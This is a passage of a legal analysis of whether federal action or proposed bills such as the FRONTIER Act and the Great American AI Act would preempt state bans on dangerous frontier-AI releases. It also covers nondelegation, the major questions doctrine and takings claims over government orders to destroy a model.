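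The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and no federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier models that a state ban could conflict with. After *Ross*, the interstate commerce argument is also weak against a ban that treats all developers alike.

The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement has a similar weakness. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where that law conflicts with federal regulation. The Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of a drug's label preempted state lawsuits over the drug's warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld damages for a woman who had lost her arm to an injection.

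The Justice Department's one major intervention did not test these theories. In April 2026 it joined xAI's Colorado suit and argued that the state's law violated equal protection because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. The department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Three days later, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), a magistrate judge delayed enforcement at the request of both xAI and Colorado, so the delay was not a finding against the state. Colorado's governor signed the replacement law on 14 May.

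As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal suit against a state frontier-AI law. The administration has applied political pressure instead. In February, according to Broadband Breakfast, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286, a disclosure bill, was "unfixable". The bill later died in the Senate.

### What a state could still forbid

Congress, unlike the president, can preempt state AI laws, but it has been reluctant to do so. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals are narrower and differ in what they would leave to the states.

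The FRONTIER Act's bar on "new substantive obligations" covers only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so a plain state ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model would probably survive. But a state licensing requirement would be void, because the bill's definition of auditing includes any certificate or approval that a developer needs before release. A capability ban would probably survive too, unless the state required developers to get an outside laboratory's certificate first.

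Developers could also argue that a state ban conflicts with the bill's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit over a missing airbag conflicted with a federal policy of letting carmakers choose among safety devices, even though the statute preserved other lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release a model, and they could say a state ban takes that choice away. The state would reply that Congress listed three subjects in the preemption clause and could have listed a fourth. The summary from Lori Trahan's office supports the state, since it describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions the act itself performs. The bill makes emergency orders the only way to stop a model for imminent danger, but that rule applies only to federal officials.

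States could also use laws that do not single out AI. The bill preserves "generally applicable" laws, so California could keep suing OpenAI for public nuisance over the Hugging Face breach. A legislature could go further and make it a crime to recklessly endanger more than 50 lives by any means. The clause would probably not affect such a law, because it would cover chemical plants as well as AI models.

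ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from an advocacy group, objects that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. It also warns that courts could apply the preemption clause to ordinary consumer and patient safety laws. The word "new" also creates doubt. California would argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they already exist, and developers would reply that the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such duties.

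The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would preempt more state law, but for a shorter time. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft's three-year preemption clause could displace state laws that impose obligations on developers, including the three aimed at frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks the preemption clause makes it harmful overall.

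The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 is broader still. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it recommends that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Such a rule would remove the main purpose of a state ban on releasing models that help terrorists.

| If Congress enacted | Would a state ban on dangerous releases survive? | What could a state still forbid? |
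|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Probably, without a licence, audit or reporting duty | Reckless endangerment by any technology; crimes by users |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's "floor" | Yes, if it protects the public more than the federal law | Anything stricter than the federal minimum |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not for three years | Probably misuse by people who are not developers |
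| White House framework | Not for misuse by others, and doubtful for loss of control | Crimes by users; general child protection offences |

Trahan had published only a summary of her floor by late November. The full text will need to specify how a court should compare a state law that bans dangerous releases but has weak reporting rules with a federal law that has strong reporting rules but no such ban.

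### Congress and its agencies

Congress has ample power to ban dangerous AI. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let it forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home-grown drugs affect the national market. Regulating a frontier model trained with chips from several states is easier to justify, even if the company that trains it uses it only internally.

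Developers could object instead that Congress had given too much of its power to an agency. A statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the officials who carry it out. Justice Rehnquist thought the workplace safety law in the Benzene case lacked one, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three.

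A risk standard would very likely pass. The FRONTIER Act directs the Commerce Department to compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk. An agency could probably also define banned capabilities, even for a criminal law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the attorney general temporarily outlaw a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Congress had told him what evidence to consider, and the drafter of a capability ban should give the agency similar instructions.

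The major questions doctrine is a greater threat to agencies that rely on old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance, and that the Clean Air Act did not clearly let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to other fuels. If the Consumer Product Safety Commission declared a frontier model an unreasonably dangerous product, or the Commerce Department turned export controls into a general licence for AI, developers would argue that Congress had not clearly authorised it. In the export case, the government would answer that courts should give it more latitude on national security. No court has ruled on either question.

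A new statute can avoid this objection by granting the power explicitly, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency suspensions. The doctrine does not limit Congress or the states. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would still decide for itself what the statute means.

### Orders to destroy a model

The Sanders–Casar bill would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. A developer could claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

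In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease killing nearby apple orchards. The owners had done nothing wrong, but the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees. A government that destroyed a dangerous model would have at least as good a reason. The developer's claim to compensation would be stronger if the model had been lawful when the company built it. It would be stronger still if the government kept a copy of the weights for its own use, since *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) required payment when the government claimed part of a farmer's raisin crop. No court appears to have decided what the government owes for a model.
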